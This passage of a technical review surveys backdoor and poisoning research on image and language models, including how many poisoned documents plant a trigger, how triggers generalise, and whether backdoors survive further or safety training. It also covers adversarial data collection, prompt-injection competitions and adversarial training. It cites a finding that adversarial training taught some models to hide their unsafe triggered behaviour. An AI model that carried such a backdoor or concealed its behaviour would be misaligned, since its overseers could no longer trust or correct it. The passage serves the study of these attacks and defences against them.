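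In another version of the sign detector, whose backdoor caused random errors, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the sticker was present. This resembles the separate term bₖ · t(x) in the simplified network. In language models, detecting the trigger and changing the output can involve different features. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that continue an English text in French or German after a fixed trigger. Some internal features distinguished texts with the trigger from others almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the language of the output. Suppressing certain other features could stop the switch in language, and activating some of them could cause it without the trigger. Finding where a model detects a trigger therefore doesn't necessarily give a defender a way to turn the behaviour off.

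### How many poisoned documents a language model needs

Gu and colleagues used a large share of poisoned images in the digit experiments, and thought it notable that an attack still worked when those images made up only 10% of the training set. Nobody could poison that share of a large language model's training text. Even 0.1%, the share in an earlier study of poisoned pretraining, would be a huge amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the share matters at all.

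They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the two smaller sizes, they also trained models on half and double that amount of clean text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, which produced 72 models.

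The attack was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is high when tokens are hard to predict from the preceding text. They compared the perplexity of what a model wrote after 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed. With 250, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

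The simplified network suggests why the number of poisoned examples might matter more than their share. Clean examples contribute nothing to the gradient of the trigger's weight, so adding more of them doesn't dilute the lesson. Souly and colleagues found nearly the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger. They fitted a formula to the success rate, where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples:

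success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, a dataset of 100,000 examples needs only three or four more poisoned examples than a dataset of 1,000 to reach the same success rate. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit about as well, so the formula is better read as a description of their experiments than as a law.

The study covered only a narrow range of backdoor behaviours, and the researchers don't know whether more complex ones, such as harmful actions by an agent in a particular context, would take more data to plant. They also didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic safety training. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, adds in its summary that the pattern may not hold for models larger than 13 billion parameters, and that earlier work found it harder to make models write insecure code or bypass their safeguards than to make them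 produce gibberish. The fine-tuning experiments did plant a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests, but an attacker who can edit a fine-tuning set has much more access than one who can only publish web pages.

Clean accuracy also measures only part of a model's ordinary behaviour. One of the fine-tuned Llama models refused every harmful request without the trigger, but it refused 39 of 100 harmless questions worded to sound harmful, compared with 6 for the original model. Most of this increase probably came from fine-tuning in general, since a model fine-tuned without poisoned data refused 29.

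### Telling a trigger from a natural feature

A developer who can't find a backdoor by testing the model might search the training data for poisoned examples. Many defences look for outliers, on the theory that poisoned examples differ from the rest. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no method can detect poisoned examples in general, because without further assumptions a trigger is just another feature of the data.

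Their argument rests on two examples from ImageNet. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and kept the correct label, "cat". A network trained on a training set that included these pictures tended to predict "cat" whenever they added a hat to a picture of something else. Every poisoned picture was a plausible picture of a cat in a hat, so a method that flagged it would also have to flag natural pictures of the same kind. In the other example, they left the training set unchanged. Adding a tennis ball to a test image made an ordinary network predict "tennis ball", just as a planted trigger would. They also cite an earlier finding that antlers do the same for "deer" on CIFAR-10.

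These examples aren't a proof, but they are hard to answer using only one dataset. A planted hat differs from a naturally common one in how the pictures came about, which the pictures don't show. Outside information can help. If a second, independently collected set of photographs shows no link between hats and cats, the link in the original set is an artifact, though it could be an accident of collection rather than an attack.

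Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence depends on an assumption that an attacker can exploit. Some defences assume that poisoned and clean examples form separate clusters inside the network, but an attacker who knows this can design examples that don't. Others assume that the trigger is small, but it can be as large as a hat. Still others assume that training on poisoned examples doesn't help the network classify clean ones, but it can when the poisoned examples are correctly labelled. Defences that guarantee resistance to a fixed number of poisoned examples need useful features to be common enough that removing any small group of examples does little harm, but many useful features in real datasets are rare.

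Their own method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be how strongly networks favour the given label, on average, on examples with some feature when exactly k training examples have it. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more example:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If p examples carry the trigger, the method requires its strength to exceed that of every other feature found in p examples, by some margin δ, at one particular point:

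s_trigger(α · p) ≥ s_other(α · p) + δ

α is the share of the training set in each random subset used to estimate the strengths. Khaddaj and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that g must be small without poisoned examples and large with all of them, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between, but this doesn't guarantee a steep rise at α · p. In one of their eight attacks on CIFAR-10, which poisoned 5% of the images, networks trained on random halves of the data had already learned the trigger fully. Adding another poisoned image made almost no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. The estimate then separated poisoned from clean images with a score of 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With subsets of 30%, the score was 0.99. They diagnosed the failure by plotting the effect of images they knew to be poisoned. A real defender wouldn't know which images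 were poisoned, but could try several subset sizes.

When the assumption holds, the method works well. The researchers trained 100,000 networks for each attack, estimated how much each training image affected the output on every other, and searched for groups of images that strongly supported one another. They removed the most suspicious 10% of images (20% in the attack just described) and trained again. Accuracy on test images with the trigger rose from 11–76% to 83–85%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Where only 1.5% of the training images were poisoned, at least 85% of the removed images were clean. Under the researchers' own definition, photographs of a rare dog breed also form a strong feature, because each one greatly improves accuracy on that breed. A defender who removes the strongest features may therefore lose some of the most useful examples.

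### Variants of the trigger and harmless look-alikes

In the simplified network, a trigger is either present or absent. Training data usually contain only these two cases, so they don't determine what a model should do when half the trigger phrase is missing or one word is different. The relevant artifact test changes the trigger while keeping the request the same.

The fine-tuned Llama model with the perfect clean score complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained its trigger. When Souly and colleagues replaced the trigger with a similar-looking phrase, the model behaved normally 93% of the time. The backdoor was fairly precise, but a user who typed a similar phrase by accident would sometimes have set it off.

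Other tests used only part of the trigger or changed its words. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) used the trigger "tell me seriously" in a task of judging whether a text is positive or negative. The full phrase worked 99.2% of the time. The word "seriously" alone worked 20.9% of the time, though some of those cases may have been ordinary errors. Keeping more words of a longer trigger raised the success rate. In image networks, by contrast, part of a trigger is often enough, according to the study. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), a model trained on the trigger "James Bond" responded much less when the words were swapped or one was missing. "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" worked less often than the original but still to a notable extent. The model had evidently learned more than an exact match, since it also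 responded to substitutes that were close to the original word in its internal representation.

It is hard to predict which variations of a trigger will also activate a backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a backdoored model that classifies texts as prompt injections or benign inputs. A reference to a numbered section of an internet standard triggered the backdoor, making the model label injections as benign. The researchers expected any technical authority followed by a section number to work, because a general pattern seemed easier to store in a small set of added weights than one exact sequence of eight tokens. They tested 42 different prefixes on the same injections, and the results pointed to a narrower rule than they had expected.

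*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its experiments, words other than the planted trigger also made backdoored models answer harmful requests, and the trigger's position hardly mattered. The training data may explain part of the disagreement. Souly and colleagues matched every poisoned request with a harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal, which teaches a model to tell the two apart. A model trained on fewer such pairs could learn to comply whenever a request contains something odd, or to refuse less often in general. An experimenter would have to insert neutral words as well to distinguish these cases.

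An attacker can limit false activations on ordinary text by choosing a trigger that almost nobody would type by accident, whereas an attack-associated word such as "ignore" is common in harmless writing. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested three backdoored models on 5,000 general queries and measured false activation rates of 0.8–1.2% for one-word triggers and at most 0.3% for longer ones. Those queries weren't written to resemble the triggers, so false activations may be more common on text that closely resembles them.

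A trigger can also be defined by meaning instead of fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studied a backdoor that responds to an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. According to the paper, a plain question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire" would not activate it. Such a backdoor is also hard to find by letting the model write freely in the hope that it reproduces its poisoned training data. Of 512 texts produced this way, only one was related to the trigger, and it was that same plain question.

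The tests from 2025 and 2026 provide little evidence about trigger look-alikes in general. Researchers mostly choose the variants by hand, often for a single trigger, and they define success differently, so the results don't yet show how closely a harmless phrase must resemble a trigger to activate the backdoor.

### Further training

Developers often train a model further after obtaining it, and this could remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues tested this by taking their backdoored American traffic sign detector, keeping its convolutional layers, and retraining the remaining layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. For a network derived from an American detector without the backdoor, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%. The Swedish classes didn't include the backdoor's original target,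 but the neurons that detected the trigger still fired and disrupted the new classification.

That result depends on leaving the neurons that detect the trigger unchanged. The simplified network would keep its backdoor forever, but real networks use the same weights for many purposes. When training continues to adjust all the weights, clean examples also alter the response to a trigger and can gradually erase the backdoor. Souly and colleagues gave Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, then continued its original training on clean text. The backdoor's success rate declined slowly, in one run roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. The speed varied with how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data, but they had too few cases to say why. With Llama, when all the poisoned examples came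 at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

Clean training also made Pythia's backdoor harder to find by testing phrases similar to the trigger. Right after the poisoning, such phrases sometimes made the model switch to German. These errors almost disappeared during clean training, well before the backdoor did. Adversarial training can apparently cause a related problem. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found it sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better and so hide the unsafe behaviour.

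Training that directly opposes the planted behaviour works faster. Souly and colleagues imitated safety training by fine-tuning their models on German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and for Pythia, 2,000 brought it almost to zero. But they knew that the backdoor produced German and trained against that. A developer who doesn't know the planted behaviour would have to hope that general safety training covers it.

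Earlier studies found mixed results on whether safety training removes backdoors. As Souly and colleagues recount, one study of poisoned pretraining found that gibberish backdoors survived safety training while backdoors for harmful compliance mostly didn't, and Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors planted after pretraining persisted more often in larger models. The 2025 experiments don't resolve the question, because their simulated safety training was small and involved only one kind of behaviour. They provide even less evidence about whether a backdoor survives a new source of data, because Pythia's clean text came from the same collection as its original training text. The change from American to Swedish signs in 2017 was a harder test of this.

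## Question-answering models trained on questions written to fool a model

In adversarial data collection, people write questions about a passage, see a model's answers, and usually earn a bonus for each question the model answers incorrectly. Unlike in a backdoor attack, nobody plants an artifact in the data, and every question can be valid and paired with the correct answer. But which questions end up in the training set still depends on that model's weaknesses.

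Researchers turned to questions written to fool a model because ordinary questions can be too easy. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) reports that the passage states the answer in nearly the same words as the question for 57 of 100 sampled SQuAD questions, compared with 8 of 100 questions that people wrote to fool the model BiDAF. A model can answer questions like those 57 by matching words, so training on harder questions might teach it to rely less on this shortcut.

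### How one model's errors shape the data

Let p(q) be how often people write a question q, and e(q) the probability that the target model gets it wrong. If the collectors keep only the questions that fooled the model, q makes up this share of the kept set:

p_kept(q) = p(q) · e(q) / ē

where ē is the model's average error rate. Suppose half of all questions ask for a date and half ask for a reason, and the model errs on 10% of the first kind and 40% of the second. Date questions then make up 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 20% of the kept set instead of 50%. The correct answer to each question stays the same, but a new model gets much less practice with dates.

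Selection can also reverse a useful cue. Suppose the first date in a passage answers 90% of date questions, and the target model always picks the first date. Selection then keeps only the date questions for which the first date is wrong. A model trained on them could learn to avoid the first date, an artifact of the selection that would make it fail on 90% of ordinary date questions.

Keeping only the questions the target model fails raises the share of wrong reference answers in the same way. If 5% of questions have a wrong reference answer, the model will seem to fail on nearly all of them. If it errs on 20% of the rest, the faulty questions make up 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.19) = 21% of the kept set.

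Questions written to fool a model reflect that model's particular weaknesses. Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same data with a different random seed, and the new copy exactly answered 19.7% of the questions that had fooled the original, so those questions had exploited accidents of one training run. Comparison questions made up 11% of the sample written against BiDAF, but only 1% of the sample written against BERT and 3% of the one written against RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT. Test sets collected this way also reflect their target. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that adversarially collected questions lower the target model's score disproportionately.

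### A randomised comparison

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) tested whether questions written to fool a model make better training data. The experiment involved 984 crowdworkers, 741 of whom wrote questions. The researchers randomly assigned the writers to three groups. One group tried to fool the language model BERT, and another tried to fool a similar model called ELECTRA. The third wrote questions without seeing a model.

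All three groups worked from the same pool of 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Writers earned $0.75 for five questions about a passage. Those facing a model earned another $0.15 for each question on which its answer had an F1 below 40%, so they could double their pay. Kaushik and colleagues then built three training sets from the BERT experiment:

1. For each passage with at least one question that fooled BERT, they counted how many of the five did so. Call this number k.
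2. The "fooled" set contains those k questions.
3. The "random" set contains k of the five questions, drawn at random whether or not they fooled BERT.
4. The standard set contains k questions about the same passage, drawn at random from those by the group without a model.

Each set had about 11,300 training questions. Kaushik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on each set ten times, and did the same with sets of about 14,600 questions from the ELECTRA experiment. Because the passages and numbers of questions match, neither can explain a difference between the trained models.

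They tested the models on the three collections by Bartolo and colleagues and on 12 other datasets collected for a 2019 competition. The table gives RoBERTa's exact-match scores, the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer, after training on the sets from the BERT experiment. Only seven of the 12 datasets have their own row, but the average covers all 12.

| Test questions | "Fooled" | "Random" | Standard |
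|---|---|---|---|
| Written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| Written to fool BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| Written to fool BiDAF | 46.3 | 48.0 | 40.0 |
| DROP (counting and comparing) | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 41.6 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| NewsQA (news articles) | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |
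| TextbookQA (school science) | 25.4 | 29.8 | 35.6 |
| SearchQA (quiz clues) | 15.3 | 17.0 | 24.9 |
| Average of the 12 datasets | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |

According to the paper's text, training on the "fooled" set instead of the standard one raised the score by 9.1 points on questions written to fool RoBERTa, 9.3 on those written to fool BERT and 6.2 on those written to fool BiDAF. The scores in its table imply gains of 10.2 points on the BERT questions and 6.3 on the BiDAF questions.

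On 11 of the 12 other datasets the order reversed, and RoBERTa did worse with the "fooled" set than with the standard set, by as much as 10.2 points on NewsQA and TextbookQA. The exception was DROP, whose questions also had to be ones that a model got wrong. When Kaushik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT itself, the standard set gave significantly better results on nine of the 12.

### Trying to fool the model and keeping only the successes

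Adversarial collection asks people to try to fool a model and then discards their failed attempts. Comparing the "random" set with the standard set shows the effect of the first step, and comparing it with the "fooled" set shows the effect of the second.

On the questions written to fool RoBERTa, 8.5 of the 9.1 points gained come from training on questions whose writers were trying to fool a model, whether or not they succeeded. Keeping only the questions that succeeded adds the other 0.6. On the questions written to fool BERT or BiDAF, the "random" set gave slightly better results than the "fooled" one. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that the process of trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding.

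That conclusion fits the gains better than the losses. Averaged over the 12 datasets, RoBERTa lost 5.9 points when trained on the "fooled" set. Only 1.3 of those points came from having writers try to fool the model, and the other 4.6 came from discarding the questions that failed to fool it. The averages for BERT and ELECTRA split similarly. Discarding the failed questions may have an even larger effect than this, because the "random" set also contains many questions that fooled BERT, which gave the exact answer to only 29.6% of the questions in the matching test set.

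The results also depend on which model the questions were written to fool. When trained on the sets from the ELECTRA experiment, RoBERTa averaged 43.4 with the "fooled" set, 45.0 with the "random" set and 45.6 with the standard set, a much smaller spread. ELECTRA averaged about the same whether it was trained on questions that had fooled it or on standard ones.

### How the questions differed

Kaushik and colleagues compared the questions in the three BERT development sets, which had 1,130 questions each. Questions beginning with "when" fell from 148 in the standard set to 103 in the "random" set and 50 in the "fooled" set. Those beginning with "who" fell from 220 to 182 and 159, while those beginning with "what" rose from 416 to 492 and 587. BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, so writers who noticed this had a reason to ask about something else. Keeping only the questions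 that fooled BERT then removed many of the date questions they still wrote.

The researchers also sorted 100 questions from each set by type. In the BERT experiment, numerical reasoning appeared in 7 of the standard questions, 18 of the "random" ones and 11 of the "fooled" ones. In the ELECTRA experiment the counts were 10, 9 and 8, so trying to fool a model doesn't generally produce more numerical reasoning. With only 100 questions per set, chance could also explain part of the difference for BERT.

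These counts show that the mix of questions changed, but they don't reveal an artifact comparable to the fixed position of an automatically inserted distractor. Kaushik and colleagues didn't test for artifacts. One way to do so would be to train a model on a sample of the "fooled" set with the same proportions of question types as the standard set. If that model still did worse on NewsQA and TriviaQA, the mix of types could not explain the result.

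The "fooled" set may well contain more errors than the standard one, because validators checked only about a fifth of all questions. One worker wrote a faulty question that asked for the number in the passage that was "one digit less than the largest number", although the instructions ruled out questions about the text itself. Validators removed most questions of this kind, but some remained.

### Mixing in ordinary questions

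Bartolo and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion a year earlier. For each of BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, they collected 10,000 training questions about SQuAD passages, keeping only questions that fooled the model. RoBERTa trained on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions had an F1 of 82.8 on SQuAD. When it was trained on the questions written against BiDAF instead, its F1 fell to 80.0 on SQuAD but rose from 62.8 to 66.9 on Natural Questions and from 39.4 to 55.4 on DROP.

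Models trained on questions written to fool a stronger model did worse on ordinary questions. RoBERTa's F1 on SQuAD fell to 75.1 when it was trained on questions written against BERT, and to 72.1 when it was trained on questions written against RoBERTa. Bartolo and colleagues think that people have to move further from ordinary questions to fool a stronger model. Harder questions may also contain more errors. When other people answered the test and validation questions, at least one of three gave the expected answer to 88.0% of those written against BiDAF and 82.6% of those written against RoBERTa. Bartolo and colleagues removed the questions that none of the three answered as expected from the test and validation sets, but didn't check the training questions individually.

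Adding the full SQuAD training set of 87,599 questions to the adversarial data removed the drop in SQuAD performance. RoBERTa scored between 86.5 and 86.7 on SQuAD with each adversarial set, compared with 86.3 when trained on SQuAD alone, and kept its gains on the adversarial questions.

But that test used the same kind of questions as the added data. Kaushik and colleagues mixed their sets with 23,100 questions from Natural Questions. On held-out questions from that source, RoBERTa's exact-match score recovered in the same way, from 41.4 with only the questions that had fooled BERT to 72.6 with the mixture, close to the 73.5 it reached with Natural Questions alone. However, its average on 12 other datasets fell from 46.6 with Natural Questions alone to 42.2 after adding the questions that had fooled BERT. Adding standard questions instead raised it to 47.7.

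This loss also depended on the target model. Adding the questions that had fooled ELECTRA raised the average from 46.6 to 48.3, though adding the matching standard questions raised it to 49.9.

### Twenty rounds against an improving model

A single round of collection may be too short, since the writers can keep exploiting the same few weaknesses. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* and retrained the target model after each one, so that writers had to find new weaknesses. They used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a text, instead of question answering.

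Crowdworkers wrote 550 statements per round on ten paragraphs. One group wrote against a model that improved over time, another against a model that never changed, and a third without a model. The researchers and five other experts, also working without a model, wrote 1,000 test statements on the same paragraphs.

For the first four rounds, the data collected without a model gave the best results. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the first group's data was 84.4% accurate and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on data collected without a model. People were 93.2% accurate. ALBERT, a model the writers had never tried to fool, was 85.8% accurate after training on the first group's data, compared with 83.1% after training on the data collected without a model.

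Wallace and colleagues checked whether the statements alone gave away the labels, a known artifact, by training a model without the paragraphs. Such a model can't do the task properly, but it guessed the correct label 75.4% of the time for the data collected without a model and 69.7% for the data collected against the improving model. Some of this difference may come from the balance of labels, because always giving the more common answer would have been right about 58.5% and 54.6% of the time, respectively. The adversarial data apparently contained somewhat less of this artifact, but still a good deal.

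The results of Wallace and colleagues conflict less with the experiment by Kaushik and colleagues than they seem to. Wallace and colleagues kept every statement that passed a check by at least three other workers, whether or not it had fooled the model, so their data resemble the "random" sets more than the "fooled" ones. The gain applied to new statements about the ten training paragraphs. On two test sets with other texts, the models from all three groups were about as accurate as the model they had started from.

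*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) gives better evidence of gains on questions from other sources. It used a smaller set of human-written adversarial questions to generate a much larger synthetic set, then filtered or relabelled the synthetic questions. Adding them to the training data improved results on nine of the 12 competition datasets and cut the rate at which crowdworkers fooled the model from 17.6% to 8.8%. The baseline was trained without synthetic data, so the gain may come from the amount and quality of the added data rather than their adversarial origin.

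### Human attacks on language models in 2026

People now write attacks on language models under similar incentives. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, a 2026 study, reports interviews with 22 people who test models by attacking them. Ten said they reuse existing datasets, and the uses they described include training models. Attacks written against one model can therefore end up in the training data of another.

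*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) shows that an attack's success can depend strongly on the model it targets. In a public competition, 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to divert 13 models with hidden instructions, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models also worked on others in 44–81% of cases, but attacks that worked on vulnerable models rarely worked on more resistant ones. Training a stronger model on attacks that beat a weak one may therefore do little to prepare it for the attacks that threaten it. The competition didn't test this by training models on the attacks.

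*PIPETTE* (2026) compared training data, but its attacks came from two automated programs. It reports that collecting more successful attacks doesn't necessarily make the trained model more robust, and suggests this is because a program can raise its success rate by repeating a few strategies across many tasks, which leaves the model vulnerable to other strategies.

Human attackers can also test a model after training. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 paid participants attacked GPT-5-Mini before and after it was trained on a dataset meant to teach language models which instructions take priority. The bounty for a successful attack was usually $510. The success rate per task fell from 36.2% to 11.7%, although the attackers made more attempts against the trained model. This is a harder test than a fixed set of old attacks because the attackers could adapt to the trained model. But the tasks came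 from the same dataset, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of tasks.

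## Robustly trained image classifiers in changed backgrounds

A network trained on one-step attacks can read the label from the perturbation, but one trained on multi-step attacks can't easily do so. Training images also contain accidental correlations, such as the one between cows and grassy backgrounds. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training can make a network rely more on such backgrounds. They derived the effect for a linear model, then tested for it in image classifiers.

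### A linear model under attack

The linear model predicts a number y from features x as a weighted sum w·x. Core features determine y, apart from random noise. Spurious features correlate with the core features but add no information about y once the core features are known. Without an attack, the best weight for every spurious feature is therefore zero.

An L2 attack adds a change δ to the features. The length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, can be at most ε.

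1. After the attack, the error is y − w·x − w·δ.
2. The term w·δ can be at most ε‖w‖ in size, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The attacker reaches this limit by changing each feature in proportion to its weight.
3. The attacker chooses the sign of δ that adds to the existing error, so the worst squared error is (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖)².

For features and noise with a Gaussian distribution, the average of this expression is

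c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖w‖)²

Here σ² is the ordinary mean squared error, c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, and c₂ = 1 − c₁² ≈ 0.36. A model can lower this loss by predicting better or by having a shorter weight vector.

An invented example shows why a shorter vector can involve the background. Suppose y exactly equals one core feature, a spurious feature has a correlation of 0.9 with that core feature, and both features have a variance of 1.

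| Weights (core, spurious) | Ordinary squared error | Loss under attack, ε = 0.1 | Loss under attack, ε = 1 | Ordinary squared error if the correlation disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

When the attacker's budget is small, using the core feature alone works best of the three. With ε = 1, a model that splits its weight between two features has a lower loss than any model that uses only the core feature, because the attacker has to divide the budget between the features. But if the correlation disappears, the ordinary error of the model with split weights rises tenfold.

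The theorem gives the form of the loss but not the weight that the spurious features receive, so Moayeri and colleagues calculated that weight numerically for two core and three spurious features. The spurious share of the squared weights grew with ε. Models that used all the features were also consistently more vulnerable to random changes in the correlations than models restricted to the core features.

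The argument assumes that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input, as an object and its background roughly are. It fits less well when they overlap, for instance when the object's own colour is the spurious feature. It also concerns the average over the whole distribution, so it doesn't describe what happens with a small training set.

### Why the kind of budget matters

An L1 attack limits the sum of the absolute changes. The attacker's best strategy is to put the entire change on the feature with the largest weight, so the penalty ε‖w‖ becomes ε times that weight. Spreading the weight evenly across features keeps the largest weight small, so L1 training also favours placing weight on spurious features.

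An L∞ attack can change every feature by up to ε at once, the same kind of limit usually placed on pixel changes in images. The penalty is therefore ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In the example, weights of 1 and 0 have the same sum as weights of 0.5 and 0.5, so splitting the weight does not reduce the penalty.

This changes if the spurious feature varies on a larger scale. If its values were three times as large, a weight of 0.17 would have the same effect as 0.5 had before, and the sum would fall from 1 to 0.67. Moayeri and colleagues state that L∞ training increases reliance on spurious features only when they vary on a larger scale than the core features. For images, this means the perturbations can disguise the object but are too small to disguise the background.

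### Twenty classifiers on changed backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. These were ResNet18 and ResNet50 networks trained against L2 and L∞ attacks, with five perturbation budgets for each attack type. The baselines were ordinarily trained networks of the same two designs.

The most direct test used ImageNet-9, which sorts ImageNet pictures into nine groups and pastes the objects onto new backgrounds. One version takes the background from another picture in the same group, and the other takes it from a random picture. Since both versions involve pasting, the difference in accuracy between them measures how much a network depends on the usual background. This gap was larger than the baseline's for nine of the ten L2-trained networks and five of the ten L∞-trained ones. For the ResNet50 trained with the largest L2 budget, the relative drop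 in accuracy from same-group to random backgrounds was 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the baseline.

In a second dataset, Waterbirds, 95% of the training birds appear in front of their usual kind of background, land or water. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new final layer on these pictures. The gap in accuracy between birds on usual and unusual backgrounds was larger than the baseline's for all ten L2-trained networks and six of the ten L∞-trained ones.

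ObjectNet is a set of photographs of household objects that people took in their own homes. Adversarially trained networks lost a larger share of their ImageNet accuracy on it than ordinary networks did. No such difference appeared on ImageNet-C, whose noise and blur affect both object and background. The ObjectNet result is weaker evidence about backgrounds than the ImageNet-9 result, though, because ObjectNet also changes the objects' rotation and the viewpoint.

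In another test, Moayeri and colleagues added noise to either the object or its surroundings and compared how much accuracy fell. Networks trained with larger L2 budgets were less sensitive to the object relative to its surroundings. L∞ training had this effect on a task with ten classes but not on the full ImageNet task with 1,000 classes. They suspect that with so many classes, a smaller perturbation is enough to make one class's background resemble another's, which would fit their condition about scale.

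Lower accuracy could explain some of these results. The ResNet50 trained with the largest L2 budget classified only 56.1% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 75.8% for the baseline, and *Corner Cases* (2025) cites the original ImageNet-9 study's finding that more accurate models rely less on backgrounds. But accuracy can't easily explain why L2 training had the stronger effect, since the ResNet50 trained with the largest L∞ budget was no more accurate, at 54.5%. A comparison with ordinary networks of equally low accuracy would better separate the effect of adversarial training from that of low accuracy.

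Moayeri and colleagues also tested whether an accidental clue can protect a network. They trained ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 pictures with a colour shift that usually matched the class, reddish for five classes and greenish for the other five. Accuracy under attack on test pictures with the same colour pattern rose as the shift matched the class more reliably. The gain was up to four times the gain on clean pictures. The shift raised one colour channel by 0.25, about eight times a pixel budget of 8/255, so an attack of that size couldn't have erased it.

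This complicates the account by Ilyas and colleagues, in which fragile features make networks vulnerable. A background can be what they call a robustly useful feature, as long as the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures. Adversarial training does not penalize a network for relying on such a feature, even though the background stops being useful when the setting changes.

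### The same pictures with different pixel values

Robustness to the attack itself also depends on properties of the data that hardly affect the task. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) showed this in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* by altering CIFAR-10 in ways that left the objects recognisable. One alteration, saturation, pushes each pixel value x away from the midpoint of 0.5:

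x̂ = sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p) / 2 + 1/2

Ding and colleagues altered images to different levels, denoted p. Level 2 leaves an image unchanged, and level 8 changes a pixel value of 0.60 to 0.83. For each level, they trained one network ordinarily and another on multi-step attacks with a budget of 8/255, then tested both on images altered in the same way.

| Saturation level | Ordinary training, clean pictures | Adversarial training, clean pictures | Adversarial training, attacked pictures |
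|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (less contrast) | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |

Between levels 1 and 16, the accuracy of ordinary networks varied by about two points, while accuracy under attack varied by 46 points. Changing the brightness of the pictures also altered robustness considerably, so the same training method could give different results on photographs taken in different light. Because Ding and colleagues retrained the networks on every version of the pictures, these results don't show how a change in lighting would affect a network that has already been trained.

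Ding and colleagues tested two explanations and found neither sufficient. Saturated pixels lie close to 0 or 1, which leaves less room for a perturbation, but letting the attack move pixels outside that range hardly changed its success. Saturation also moves pictures of different classes further apart, but when the researchers gave two versions of MNIST the same distance between classes, 89.6% of one network's predictions survived the attack, compared with 98.5% of the other's.

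### Attacks that hide the object, with few examples

Adversarial training can lower accuracy even under the attack used in training. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) reports this for "directed attacks", which reduce the visible information about the class without removing it. Examples are a small black square over part of the picture, motion blur on a bird, and a change in the bird's lighting.

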